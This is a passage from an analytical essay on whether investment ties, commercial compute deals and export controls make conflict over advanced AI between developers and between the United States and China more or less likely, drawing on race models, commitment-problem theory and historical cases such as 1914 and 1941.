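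Shares are also easy to sell. A government planning an attack could sell first, or bet on the price falling and profit from the damage. It would struggle to sell $2 trillion of stock unnoticed, but it could sell a smaller amount. Lock-up agreements, which stop early investors from selling for months after an IPO, would make a stake a better deterrent if they lasted for years.

The formula fails if the rival fears for its survival. A developer or state powerful enough to overthrow a foreign government could also stop paying that government's dividends, so no stake would be large enough.

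### Open capital markets and war

The best evidence on whether investment prevents war comes from studies of countries. Gartzke (2007), in *The Capitalist Peace*, found that states with developed economies, free markets and similar interests have fewer militarized disputes and wars. He also found that these factors explain the peace among democracies, which most scholars had credited to democracy.

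One possible reason for such a pattern is that war costs investors money. This may not prevent disputes, because a government that knows its opponent would lose heavily from a war can demand more. *Observing the capitalist peace* (2014) examines another possible explanation, that open capital markets help a government show whether its threats are serious. When such a government threatens war, investors sell and the economy suffers. If it repeats the threat anyway, the other side can see that it is serious and back down before fighting starts.

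This would help in some disputes over AI. If Washington threatened to block a Chinese chip project and stood by the threat despite a stock market crash, Beijing would learn that Washington was serious. It would help much less if Beijing already believed the threat but feared the United States would soon be too powerful to bargain with.

Gartzke's statistics are also open to dispute. Han argues in *The capitalist peace revisited* that missing data and flaws in the model weaken the result. Duck of Minerva's *Commercial Peace Update* (2005) collected objections to an earlier version, which used data on economic freedom from 1970 to 1995. Most of those years were in the Cold War, when countries with free markets were usually on the same side. One critic thought that Greece and Turkey, which came close to war several times, backed off because they feared the United States rather than the financial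 markets.

The standard counterexample is the First World War, which broke out when capital moved freely across Europe. French savers had lent heavily to Russia, France's ally, and some of the money built railways that could carry Russian troops toward Germany. The loans strengthened the alliance, and the railways alarmed German generals. The money that American allies are now investing in American developers could alarm China in the same way.

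AI could also weaken one cause of the capitalist peace. Gartzke argues that rich countries gain little from conquest because modern wealth depends on skilled people and willing investors, who are hard to capture. Solar farms, data centers and automated factories would be easier to capture if they needed few people to run them. At the upper levels of the ladder, land would again be a major source of wealth.

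### Airlines with the same shareholders

Shared owners might also persuade companies to compete less fiercely. Large fund managers such as BlackRock and Vanguard own shares in several competing airlines. If one airline cuts its fares to take passengers from another, their funds gain on one holding and lose on the other. The funds would earn more if neither airline cut its fares.

The economists José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu looked for this effect on US airline routes in *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (2018) and estimated that shared ownership raised ticket prices by 3 to 7 percent. Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone disagreed in *Common Ownership Does Not Have Anticompetitive Effects in the Airline Industry* (2022). The 2018 paper's measure combined who owned the airlines with the airlines' market shares on each route. Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone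 found that the market shares produced the correlation with prices and that ownership contributed nothing. The 2018 result also depended on assumptions about who controlled airlines during bankruptcy.

The second study is more convincing, because prices and market shares affect each other regardless of who owns the companies. Even the first study found only a small effect. If the same effect occurred in AI, developers with common owners might spend a little less on beating each other and take a little longer over safety tests.

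There is no sign yet that shared investment makes conflict among developers less likely. Bostrom notes that BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street together control about a quarter of the votes in America's largest listed companies. Those companies include the hyperscalers, which are still rapidly increasing their capital spending. Founders hold the controlling votes at Alphabet and Meta, so the funds couldn't make either company slow down.

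### Who owns and rents to whom now

When Bostrom wrote his paper, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI were all private. Anthropic has since gone public, and so has SpaceX, which owns xAI, so ordinary investors can buy shares in both. This brings the industry closer to the first element of his model. But control has not spread with ownership. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the two companies' stakes consist entirely of non-voting shares. The seven Anthropic founders' company was expected to hold 50.1 percent of the votes, according to *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (EconoTimes, 2026).

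Foreign governments have small stakes in AI developers. GIC, which invests Singapore's reserves, has put more than $4.5 billion into Anthropic, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*. Even if that stake had tripled in value, it would be less than 1 percent of a company worth $1.5 trillion. Taiwan has an indirect interest through TSMC's shares.

Google's 13.4 percent stake gives it some reason to want Anthropic to do well, but not enough to stop competing with it. If a customer switches from Google's Gemini to Anthropic's Claude, Google loses the profit from that customer and gets back, through its shares, 13.4 cents of each dollar that Anthropic earns. Anthropic would have to earn about $7.50 for every dollar Google lost for the shares alone to offset the loss. Google also earns money when Anthropic rents Google's chips or sells Claude through Google's cloud, which offsets some of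 the loss. Cloud marketplaces, including Google's, Amazon's and Microsoft's, brought in about 44 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

The same ties give Google and Amazon ways to hurt Anthropic. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that they can see some of its prices and might give their own projects priority when computing is scarce. Lina Khan, who began an inquiry into such deals when she chaired the Federal Trade Commission, still sees deep conflicts of interest in them.

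SpaceX even rents computers to its competitors. Google has agreed to pay it $920 million a month until mid-2029, according to The Straits Times' *SpaceX inks $38.7 billion computing power deal with Google* (2026). Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers Anthropic's full order, and reportedly already accounts for 34.5 percent of SpaceX's revenue, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres*. The two customers together provide more than half of SpaceX's revenue, according to Udinmwen's *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (2026).

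Renting compute to rivals seems to have changed Elon Musk's priorities. In August he temporarily renamed an engineers' group chat "Sell compute because we can't compete", according to IBTimes UK's *'Can't Beat Them, Rent to Them'*. In November SpaceX broke up the 60-person team behind its image and video generator. A company that earns more from its rivals' models than from its own has less to gain from sabotaging them.

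That restraint could disappear quickly. The 90-day exit clause in Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX takes effect in early 2027. Daily Pakistan's *Google, Anthropic commit Billions to SpaceX as Musk expands AI Empire* describes similar terms for Google. Eliahou Ontiveros and his co-authors expect SpaceX to charge $30 billion to $50 billion a year for each gigawatt. At those prices, Anthropic is renting between 0.7 and 1.2 gigawatts, or 15 to 25 percent of the five gigawatts that Dylan Patel expects the company to have at the end of 2026. Musk could therefore take away a large part of a rival's computing within three months. While computing stays this scarce, he could probably rent the capacity to someone else and lose little money.

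### Where the links stop

Nearly all these ties connect American companies to one another or to investors in friendly countries. Amazon and Google were never likely to sabotage Anthropic, since they can settle their disputes in court. The ties are weakest between the United States and China, which have no court that both would obey.

Chinese investors, whom Bostrom's plan would welcome, have had trouble buying shares in American developers even in public offerings. The Business Times' *China investors being shut out as some American AI firms, including SpaceX* (2026) reported the first exclusions in June. In November, according to Gestión's *Anthropic excluye a inversionistas de China y Hong Kong*, several banks refused orders for Anthropic's IPO from institutions in mainland China and Hong Kong, or told the institutions they were unlikely to get any shares. Some of the people involved said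 this was partly because of ITAR, the American rules on trade in defense products.

Chinese investors could still buy SpaceX shares on the open market after its listing, and those shares would give them the same interest in the company's survival as shares bought in the IPO. But a stake large enough to influence Beijing would draw scrutiny from the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which can block foreigners from acquiring control and sometimes a significant minority holding. It can also limit their votes and their access to information.

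Americans also face barriers to investing in Chinese developers. Since January 2025, the United States has banned some private investments in Chinese developers of advanced AI and required investors to report others. Americans can still buy shares in listed companies such as Alibaba, but they have few ways to own part of a private Chinese developer.

Trade in the products themselves is also shrinking. Anthropic doesn't offer its models in China or Hong Kong, and it recently blocked people traveling there. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic has warned investors that the US may further limit dealings with Chinese customers, and that China may retaliate against American models. With each new restriction, fewer people in either country would lose money if the other country's developers were harmed.

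Some Chinese investors are looking for ways around the rules. Gestión reported that the family office of one technology founder tried to order Anthropic shares through a trust in the British Virgin Islands, and that others considered swaps, contracts that pay out as if the investor owned the shares. Such stakes would do little to prevent conflict, because an owner who has to hide an investment can't easily lobby Beijing to protect it.

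## Does competitive investment make conflict more likely?

Few investors own shares in both American and Chinese developers, so shareholders can do little to restrain the two governments best able to attack each other's developers. Most commercial rivals compete without attacking each other, but AI may be different because coming first could be worth so much. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI to the Industrial Revolution, which let a few countries pull far ahead of the rest, and says the Trump administration is laying the groundwork for American dominance. A rival that takes this seriously has reason to hurry, and perhaps to attack before it falls too far behind.

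### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI in which precautions slow a team down. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s, in which case the winner gets a payoff of 1 and every other team gets 1 − e, where e measures enmity between teams. Otherwise the AI causes a disaster and everyone gets 0. Teams don't care who wins if e = 0, and a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster if e = 1.

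Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All the teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one of them cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε ÷ μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the cases it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

s × e ÷ μ = 1 ÷ n, so s = μ ÷ (e × n)

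with s limited to 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − s. The table gives the results for μ = 1, along with two cases in which the teams know more.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

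Enmity between teams always increases the danger, and adding teams usually does. Information about capabilities also increases it, because a team that knows it is weak has to take more risks to compete, and a leader that sees a close rival cuts its own precautions to stay ahead. Satellite photographs and company filings could therefore calm governments while making developers race harder. Adding teams reduces the danger only when each team knows just its own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking, because the winner is then probably a strong team that didn't need to take those risks.

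The percentages are illustrations, and the disaster in the model is an accident, not a war. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that the model also simplifies by assuming the disaster hurts every team equally. The teams can't attack each other, and their capability is a matter of luck, whereas real developers buy much of theirs. If developers can all raise enough money to buy similar numbers of chips, their capabilities will be close together, which corresponds to a low μ. As μ approaches 0, the teams in the model take no precautions.

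An accident-prone race can still lead to conflict, because a government that expects a foreign developer to cause a disaster in the government's own country has a reason to stop that developer by force.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which even the threat of a very large disaster doesn't make states slow down, because the fear of coming second outweighs the value of waiting. A state that expects its rival to go ahead gains little safety by holding back, since the disaster would reach it anyway. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), however, argues that the rival's choice isn't fixed. Racing makes an opponent more likely to race, and the benefits of winning may be smaller than they look. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-interest could even lead countries to a moratorium.

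How to restrain the race depends mainly on what each government would do if it were certain the other had stopped. Inspections might be enough for a government that would rather stop too, but only a penalty could hold back one that would race anyway. Official talk of dominance suggests that Washington would keep racing, though a serious accident could change that.

### Do debt and shareholders make developers hurry?

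Borrowed money makes delay more expensive. Anthropic has to pay about $70 billion for computing within a year whether or not it has a new model to sell. Five gigawatts of chips cost their owner about $15 billion every six months, based on Epoch AI's figures. A developer that paused for safety tests could keep earning money from its older models, but it would lose customers to rivals with newer ones.

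Debt can also make shareholders prefer a bad gamble. Suppose a developer owes $100 billion. If it tests its next model for six months, the company will be worth $110 billion. If it releases the model now, the company is equally likely to be worth $160 billion or $40 billion, an average of $100 billion. Shareholders would keep $10 billion after debt if the company tests, but an average of $30 billion if it releases now, because they would get either $60 billion or nothing, and lenders would bear most of the loss in the bad outcome.

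This temptation is strongest for companies near bankruptcy, and the leading developers are not in that position. Anthropic, for example, has about $230 billion in cash. A weaker developer trying to catch up before its large debts fall due would be more worrying.

Shareholders might slow the race by objecting to lost revenue. Dwarkesh Patel, in his August conversation with Dylan Patel on the Dwarkesh Podcast, imagined a developer with 20 gigawatts that moved 2 of them from serving customers to training. At $100 billion of annual revenue per gigawatt, it would give up $200 billion a year, and he expected public investors to object. Dylan Patel thought boards would choose training anyway because they believe AGI will be worth more.

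So far, the need for outside money hasn't prevented pauses. Dylan Patel said in the same conversation that OpenAI had stopped training for two weeks, and that it and Anthropic were holding back their best models. Three months later, investors ordered far more Anthropic shares than they could get.

According to *Can Socially Minded Governance Control the Artificial General Intelligence Beast?*, investors who care about safety can't do much by funding a careful competitor. In the paper's model, such a competitor could displace unsafe products only at a prohibitive cost, so it doesn't deter other companies from building them.

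### Why a declining state might attack

War destroys things that both sides want, so two governments that agreed on who would probably win could both do better by dividing the prize in advance. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, found essentially two reasons why rational states fight anyway. They may hide their strength or resolve in order to get a better deal, or they may be unable to trust each other to keep one. The second reason, called the commitment problem, is most dangerous when power is shifting.

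Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a general version. Suppose a rising state would have a 30 percent chance of winning a war today and a 70 percent chance next year, and that war would destroy 20 percent of everything at stake. If the declining state attacks now, it can expect

70% × 80% = 56 percent of the original value

If the declining state waits, the rising state will be the one that can get 56 percent by fighting. The rising state will then accept nothing less, leaving at most 44 percent for the declining state, so the declining state attacks. The rising state would promise it 60 percent forever to avoid the war, but nothing would stop the rising state from breaking that promise next year.

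If both states care enough about the future, the declining one attacks whenever

shift in the chance of winning > share destroyed ÷ (1 − share destroyed)

When war destroys 20 percent, the threshold is 25 percentage points.

The speed of the shift matters as much as its size, because the rising state can make concessions while it is still weak. At the extreme, it could hand over everything for the N years it takes to become strong. If the declining state discounts the future at 5 percent a year, peace is then worth 1 − 0.56 × 0.95ᴺ to it. That is 47 percent with one year of concessions, less than the 56 percent it expects from attacking, and 57 percent with five years. A shift that would cause war if it took one year could therefore pass peacefully if it took five.

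Some historical evidence supports the theory. Duck of Minerva reports that between 1816 and 2001 wars were more frequent when a large shift in power was visibly coming. But Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, point out that by this logic rising states should keep the peace and wait while their power grows, which Germany and Japan did not do before the Second World War. A rising state may also fight if it thinks a stronger state is about to stop its rise.

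### How long a lead is too long?

Ordinary economic growth rarely shifts power this quickly. A country that outgrows an equal rival by 3 percentage points a year needs about 37 years to reach three times the rival's size, while one whose economy doubles every year needs 19 months.

The table applies Powell's condition to two states that start equal, when only one has begun to double its output every year. It assumes that each state's chance of winning equals its share of their combined output, which is crude but shows the scale of the effect.

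| Share of value that fighting destroys | Shift that makes attacking worthwhile | Lead that produces it |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 points | 4 months |
| 10% | 11 points | 8 months |
| 20% | 25 points | 19 months |
| One-third | 50 points | Never |

A war between nuclear powers would probably destroy far more than a third of what both sides value, so on these assumptions no lead makes one worthwhile. Covert sabotage would destroy much less and could become tempting within months. A government considering sabotage should weigh the risk that it leads to war, but might underestimate that risk.

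Davidson and Hadshar warn in Forethought's note on the industrial explosion that a country leading in AI and robotics might quickly become dominant both economically and militarily. Binder calculates that if economies double every year, a country with a two-year head start would have four times its rival's production, which could include four times as many drones and shells. He adds that even if the United States and China agreed not to automate, they would have to stop every other country from doing it, and the temptation to automate would never go away.

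Bostrom calls an advantage large enough for complete world domination a decisive strategic advantage. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines whether a lead could become permanent without any fighting. If all economies grow at the same rate, their relative sizes stay the same. But if growth speeds up as an economy gets larger, a bloc with more than half of world output could increase its share to over 99 percent.

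The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and with its allies more than half. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Forethought thinks a comparable rise could take the United States to about 70 percent. No country makes everything it needs, so cutting off trade would hurt the leading country too, though a fast-growing economy could recover quickly.

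A stronger reason to expect rivals to keep up is that they can copy technologies the leader has to invent, for example by taking a robot apart or training their models on a better model's answers. American developers would also earn a lot by running factories in Germany and elsewhere, so much of the new industry would be abroad. Forethought tentatively concludes that a country could outgrow the rest of the world only through a determined effort to stop technology from spreading, and thinks this would most likely happen if America and its allies extended their controls on chip exports.

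Close competition might prevent a decisive lead. According to Dylan Patel, the leading Chinese developers other than ByteDance have only 100 to 200 megawatts of computing each, yet their models are not far behind the publicly available American ones. A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argued that leaks and spying happen at human speed, so rivals couldn't use them to keep up with a country whose technology was advancing 100 times faster than normal. This argument is convincing for know-how spread across thousands of factories, but less so for an AI model, which a thief can copy all at once.

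Construction also takes time. In Binder's model of the transition from today's economy, energy output takes about five and a half years to triple, and rivals could watch it happen. That pace may be slow enough for a rising state to buy off a declining one.

Software progress inside a developer could be much faster than the buildout and harder to see. Dylan Patel suggests that a developer might keep its best model to itself for six months, and that lead matters more as AI speeds up research. The buildout is therefore less likely than the software running on it to cause a sudden shift in power.

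Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) warns that countries outside the leading project might steal its models, cut corners on safety or launch strikes to stop it. It recommends giving them large benefits and credible assurances that nobody will violate their sovereignty. But a promise alone is hard to believe, for the reason Powell gives. Outsiders would be safer if they could threaten to withhold something the leader still needed, such as parts for making chips. That protection would last only until the leader could make the parts itself.

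### Two developers with most of the computers

The race may soon have fewer serious competitors. Dylan Patel expects OpenAI and Anthropic to take 40 to 50 percent of the world's new AI capacity in 2027, up from about 30 percent in 2026. If the trend continues, he expects them to control most of the world's usable computing power by the end of 2028. The two companies earn more from each gigawatt than others do, so they can outbid them for new capacity.

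By Dylan Patel's own numbers, OpenAI and Anthropic would need a further jump in their share to have half the world's computing power at the end of 2028. If all chips installed since the start of 2026 are four times as efficient as older ones, the two developers would need about two-thirds of the computing power added in 2028. Patel thinks taking 70 percent would force them to pay $25 billion to $50 billion a year per gigawatt, compared with $10 billion to $15 billion now. He also says that regulators could break the trend by delaying the two developers' best models, and that Meta and SpaceX are building enough that either could plausibly become a third contender. OpenAI and Anthropic would rent much of their computing power, and an owner such as SpaceX could take some of it back.

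Having fewer teams should make the race safer, but a more valuable prize makes losing worse. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, "enmity" measures how bad it is for a team if a rival wins. Five teams that know each other's capabilities and have an enmity of 0.5 face a 67 percent chance of disaster, and two teams with an enmity of 1 face the same chance. If concentration cut the number of developers from five to two but doubled what each stood to lose, the risk would therefore stay the same.

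The benefits of leading in AI do seem to be growing. Dwarkesh Patel estimates that a leading developer's supply of AI labor, at a given level of ability, grows about tenfold a year. OpenAI might go from the equivalent of 10 million workers in 2026 to a billion in 2028. At that rate, a developer six months ahead of a rival would have about three times as much AI labor.

If two American companies controlled most of the world's computing power, the US government could regulate them more easily than it could twenty, and could order both to slow down at once. But China would see that its rival could commandeer both companies, and it would have fewer organizations to sabotage.

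### The threat of sabotage

The March 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy* proposed using this vulnerability to keep the peace. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argued that no great power would let another build an AI that could dominate it. Each could spy on the other's projects, disrupt them with cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb the data centers. They expected this threat to deter both sides from trying for dominance, and called the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They also suggested building data centers far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

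Critics, including analysts at RAND, an American research organization, doubt the comparison with nuclear weapons. A nuclear attack is obvious, but no clear event marks when an AI project becomes intolerable. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, while this proposal requires a state to strike first, based on uncertain intelligence, against a country that may have nuclear weapons. A state that expected sabotage might also hide its work or hurry to finish it.

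Data centers are easy to find and hard to protect. A gigawatt site can't move, and it depends on power plants and transformers that take a long time to replace. That could give an advantage to whoever attacks first. Fearon illustrates the problem with two gunslingers who both prefer peace to a duel, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. With no one to enforce a truce, neither can trust the other to keep it. In his model, no peace is stable if attacking first raises a state's chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined losses from fighting, measured as a share of what is at stake. For example, if a state would win 60 percent of the time by striking first and 40 percent by striking second, peace is unstable when those losses are less than 20 percent of the stakes.

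Destroying buildings may not stop a project, though. Dylan Patel says the main training run for Anthropic's Mythos used less than 200 megawatts for about two months. A developer with five gigawatts could lose 95 percent of its capacity and still have enough for a run of that size. It would lose most of its capacity for research, which uses far more computing than the final run, so its progress would slow. To stop it completely, an attacker would have to find nearly every site and probably keep attacking as the developer rebuilt.

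The threat of sabotage could make a race for dominance more expensive, but it is a poor basis for lasting peace. The threat works best if each side can see what the other is doing and both have agreed on what would provoke an attack. Governments that could agree on that might also be able to agree on inspections.

### Taiwan and export controls

Taiwan's chip factories are a more valuable target than any data center. China claims the island, and the United States relies on it for most of the chips in its AI buildout. A blockade or invasion would probably stop production even if the factories survived, because they need a steady supply of foreign materials, parts and engineers. China could therefore cut off the American supply of chips much more easily than it could use the factories itself.

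American export controls have helped give the United States much better access to chips than China. In 2022, according to Dylan Patel, the United States added 45 to 50 percent of the world's new computing capacity and China added 30 to 35 percent. The American share of new AI capacity is now about 70 percent, and China's is less than 10 percent. He attributes the gap partly to the controls and partly to American investors' greater willingness to bet on startups. Chinese companies still get smuggled chips, and he expects their own factories to grow quickly from 2028.

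A widening American lead over China can make AI development safer but conflict more likely. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when every team can see the others' capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity between teams. A larger lead therefore lets American developers take more precautions. But China can also see how far it might fall behind, and in Powell's model a declining state attacks in that situation. The controls would do most good if America used its lead to slow down and offered China something in return for waiting. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that the rivalry has instead held back an international framework for safe AI.

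Attacking Taiwan would be a slow way for China to catch up. If a war stopped chip production everywhere except China at the end of 2028, the rest of the world would have at least 170 gigawatts of chips, on Dylan Patel's figures. If chips last five years, about 60 gigawatts would remain at the end of 2032. Patel thinks China could add 50 gigawatts in 2029, equivalent to about 20 gigawatts of American chips. If China added that much every year, it would move ahead during 2032.

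This example overstates China's gain, because factories in America and South Korea would keep running and Chinese ones would lose foreign supplies. A government that feared a decisive American lead within a year or two would gain little from destroying the factories, because their chips would already be in Texas. A government that expected a long contest would have a stronger motive to destroy them.

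### Trade expectations and 1914

Chinese companies still buy many ordinary chips from Taiwan, which gives Beijing a reason to leave the chip factories alone. In *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015), the political scientist Dale Copeland argues that this kind of reason lasts only as long as leaders expect the trade to continue. A state that depends on imports and expects a rival to cut them off may decide to fight while it still has them.

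The First World War is an important test of this argument. Germany traded heavily with all its main enemies and supplied nearly half of Russia's imports in 1913. Copeland argues that German leaders feared losing access to foreign markets and raw materials as other powers protected their empires. Germany's trade treaty with Russia was due to expire in 1917.

The Russian army's expansion was due to finish in 1917 too, and Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, wanted war before then. The commitment problem explains his reasoning even if trade played no part. Fearon emphasizes a third cause, that each side misjudged the other's resolve. Russia's foreign minister warned Germany on July 21 that Russia would not tolerate military action against Serbia. German leaders thought he was bluffing, since he would have said the same thing whether or not Russia intended to fight.

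The evidence from July 1914 supports the explanations based on Moltke's fear and misjudged bluffs better than it supports Copeland's, because the decision-makers talked much more about armies and alliances than about tariffs. But the war does show that extensive trade is not enough to keep the peace.

Copeland's argument fits Japan in 1941 better. The United States had supplied most of Japan's oil until it cut off exports that summer. Japan's leaders knew their navy would run out of fuel, and they attacked Pearl Harbor in December.

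China's position is less desperate than Japan's was. Its leaders have good reason to expect the restrictions on advanced chips to continue, but most of its other trade with rich countries goes on. Extending the controls to goods the whole Chinese economy needs would be more dangerous. China can also learn to make advanced chips itself, while Japan couldn't drill for oil it didn't have. As its own chip factories improve, China will have less reason to fight over Taiwan's, but also less to lose if a war destroys them.
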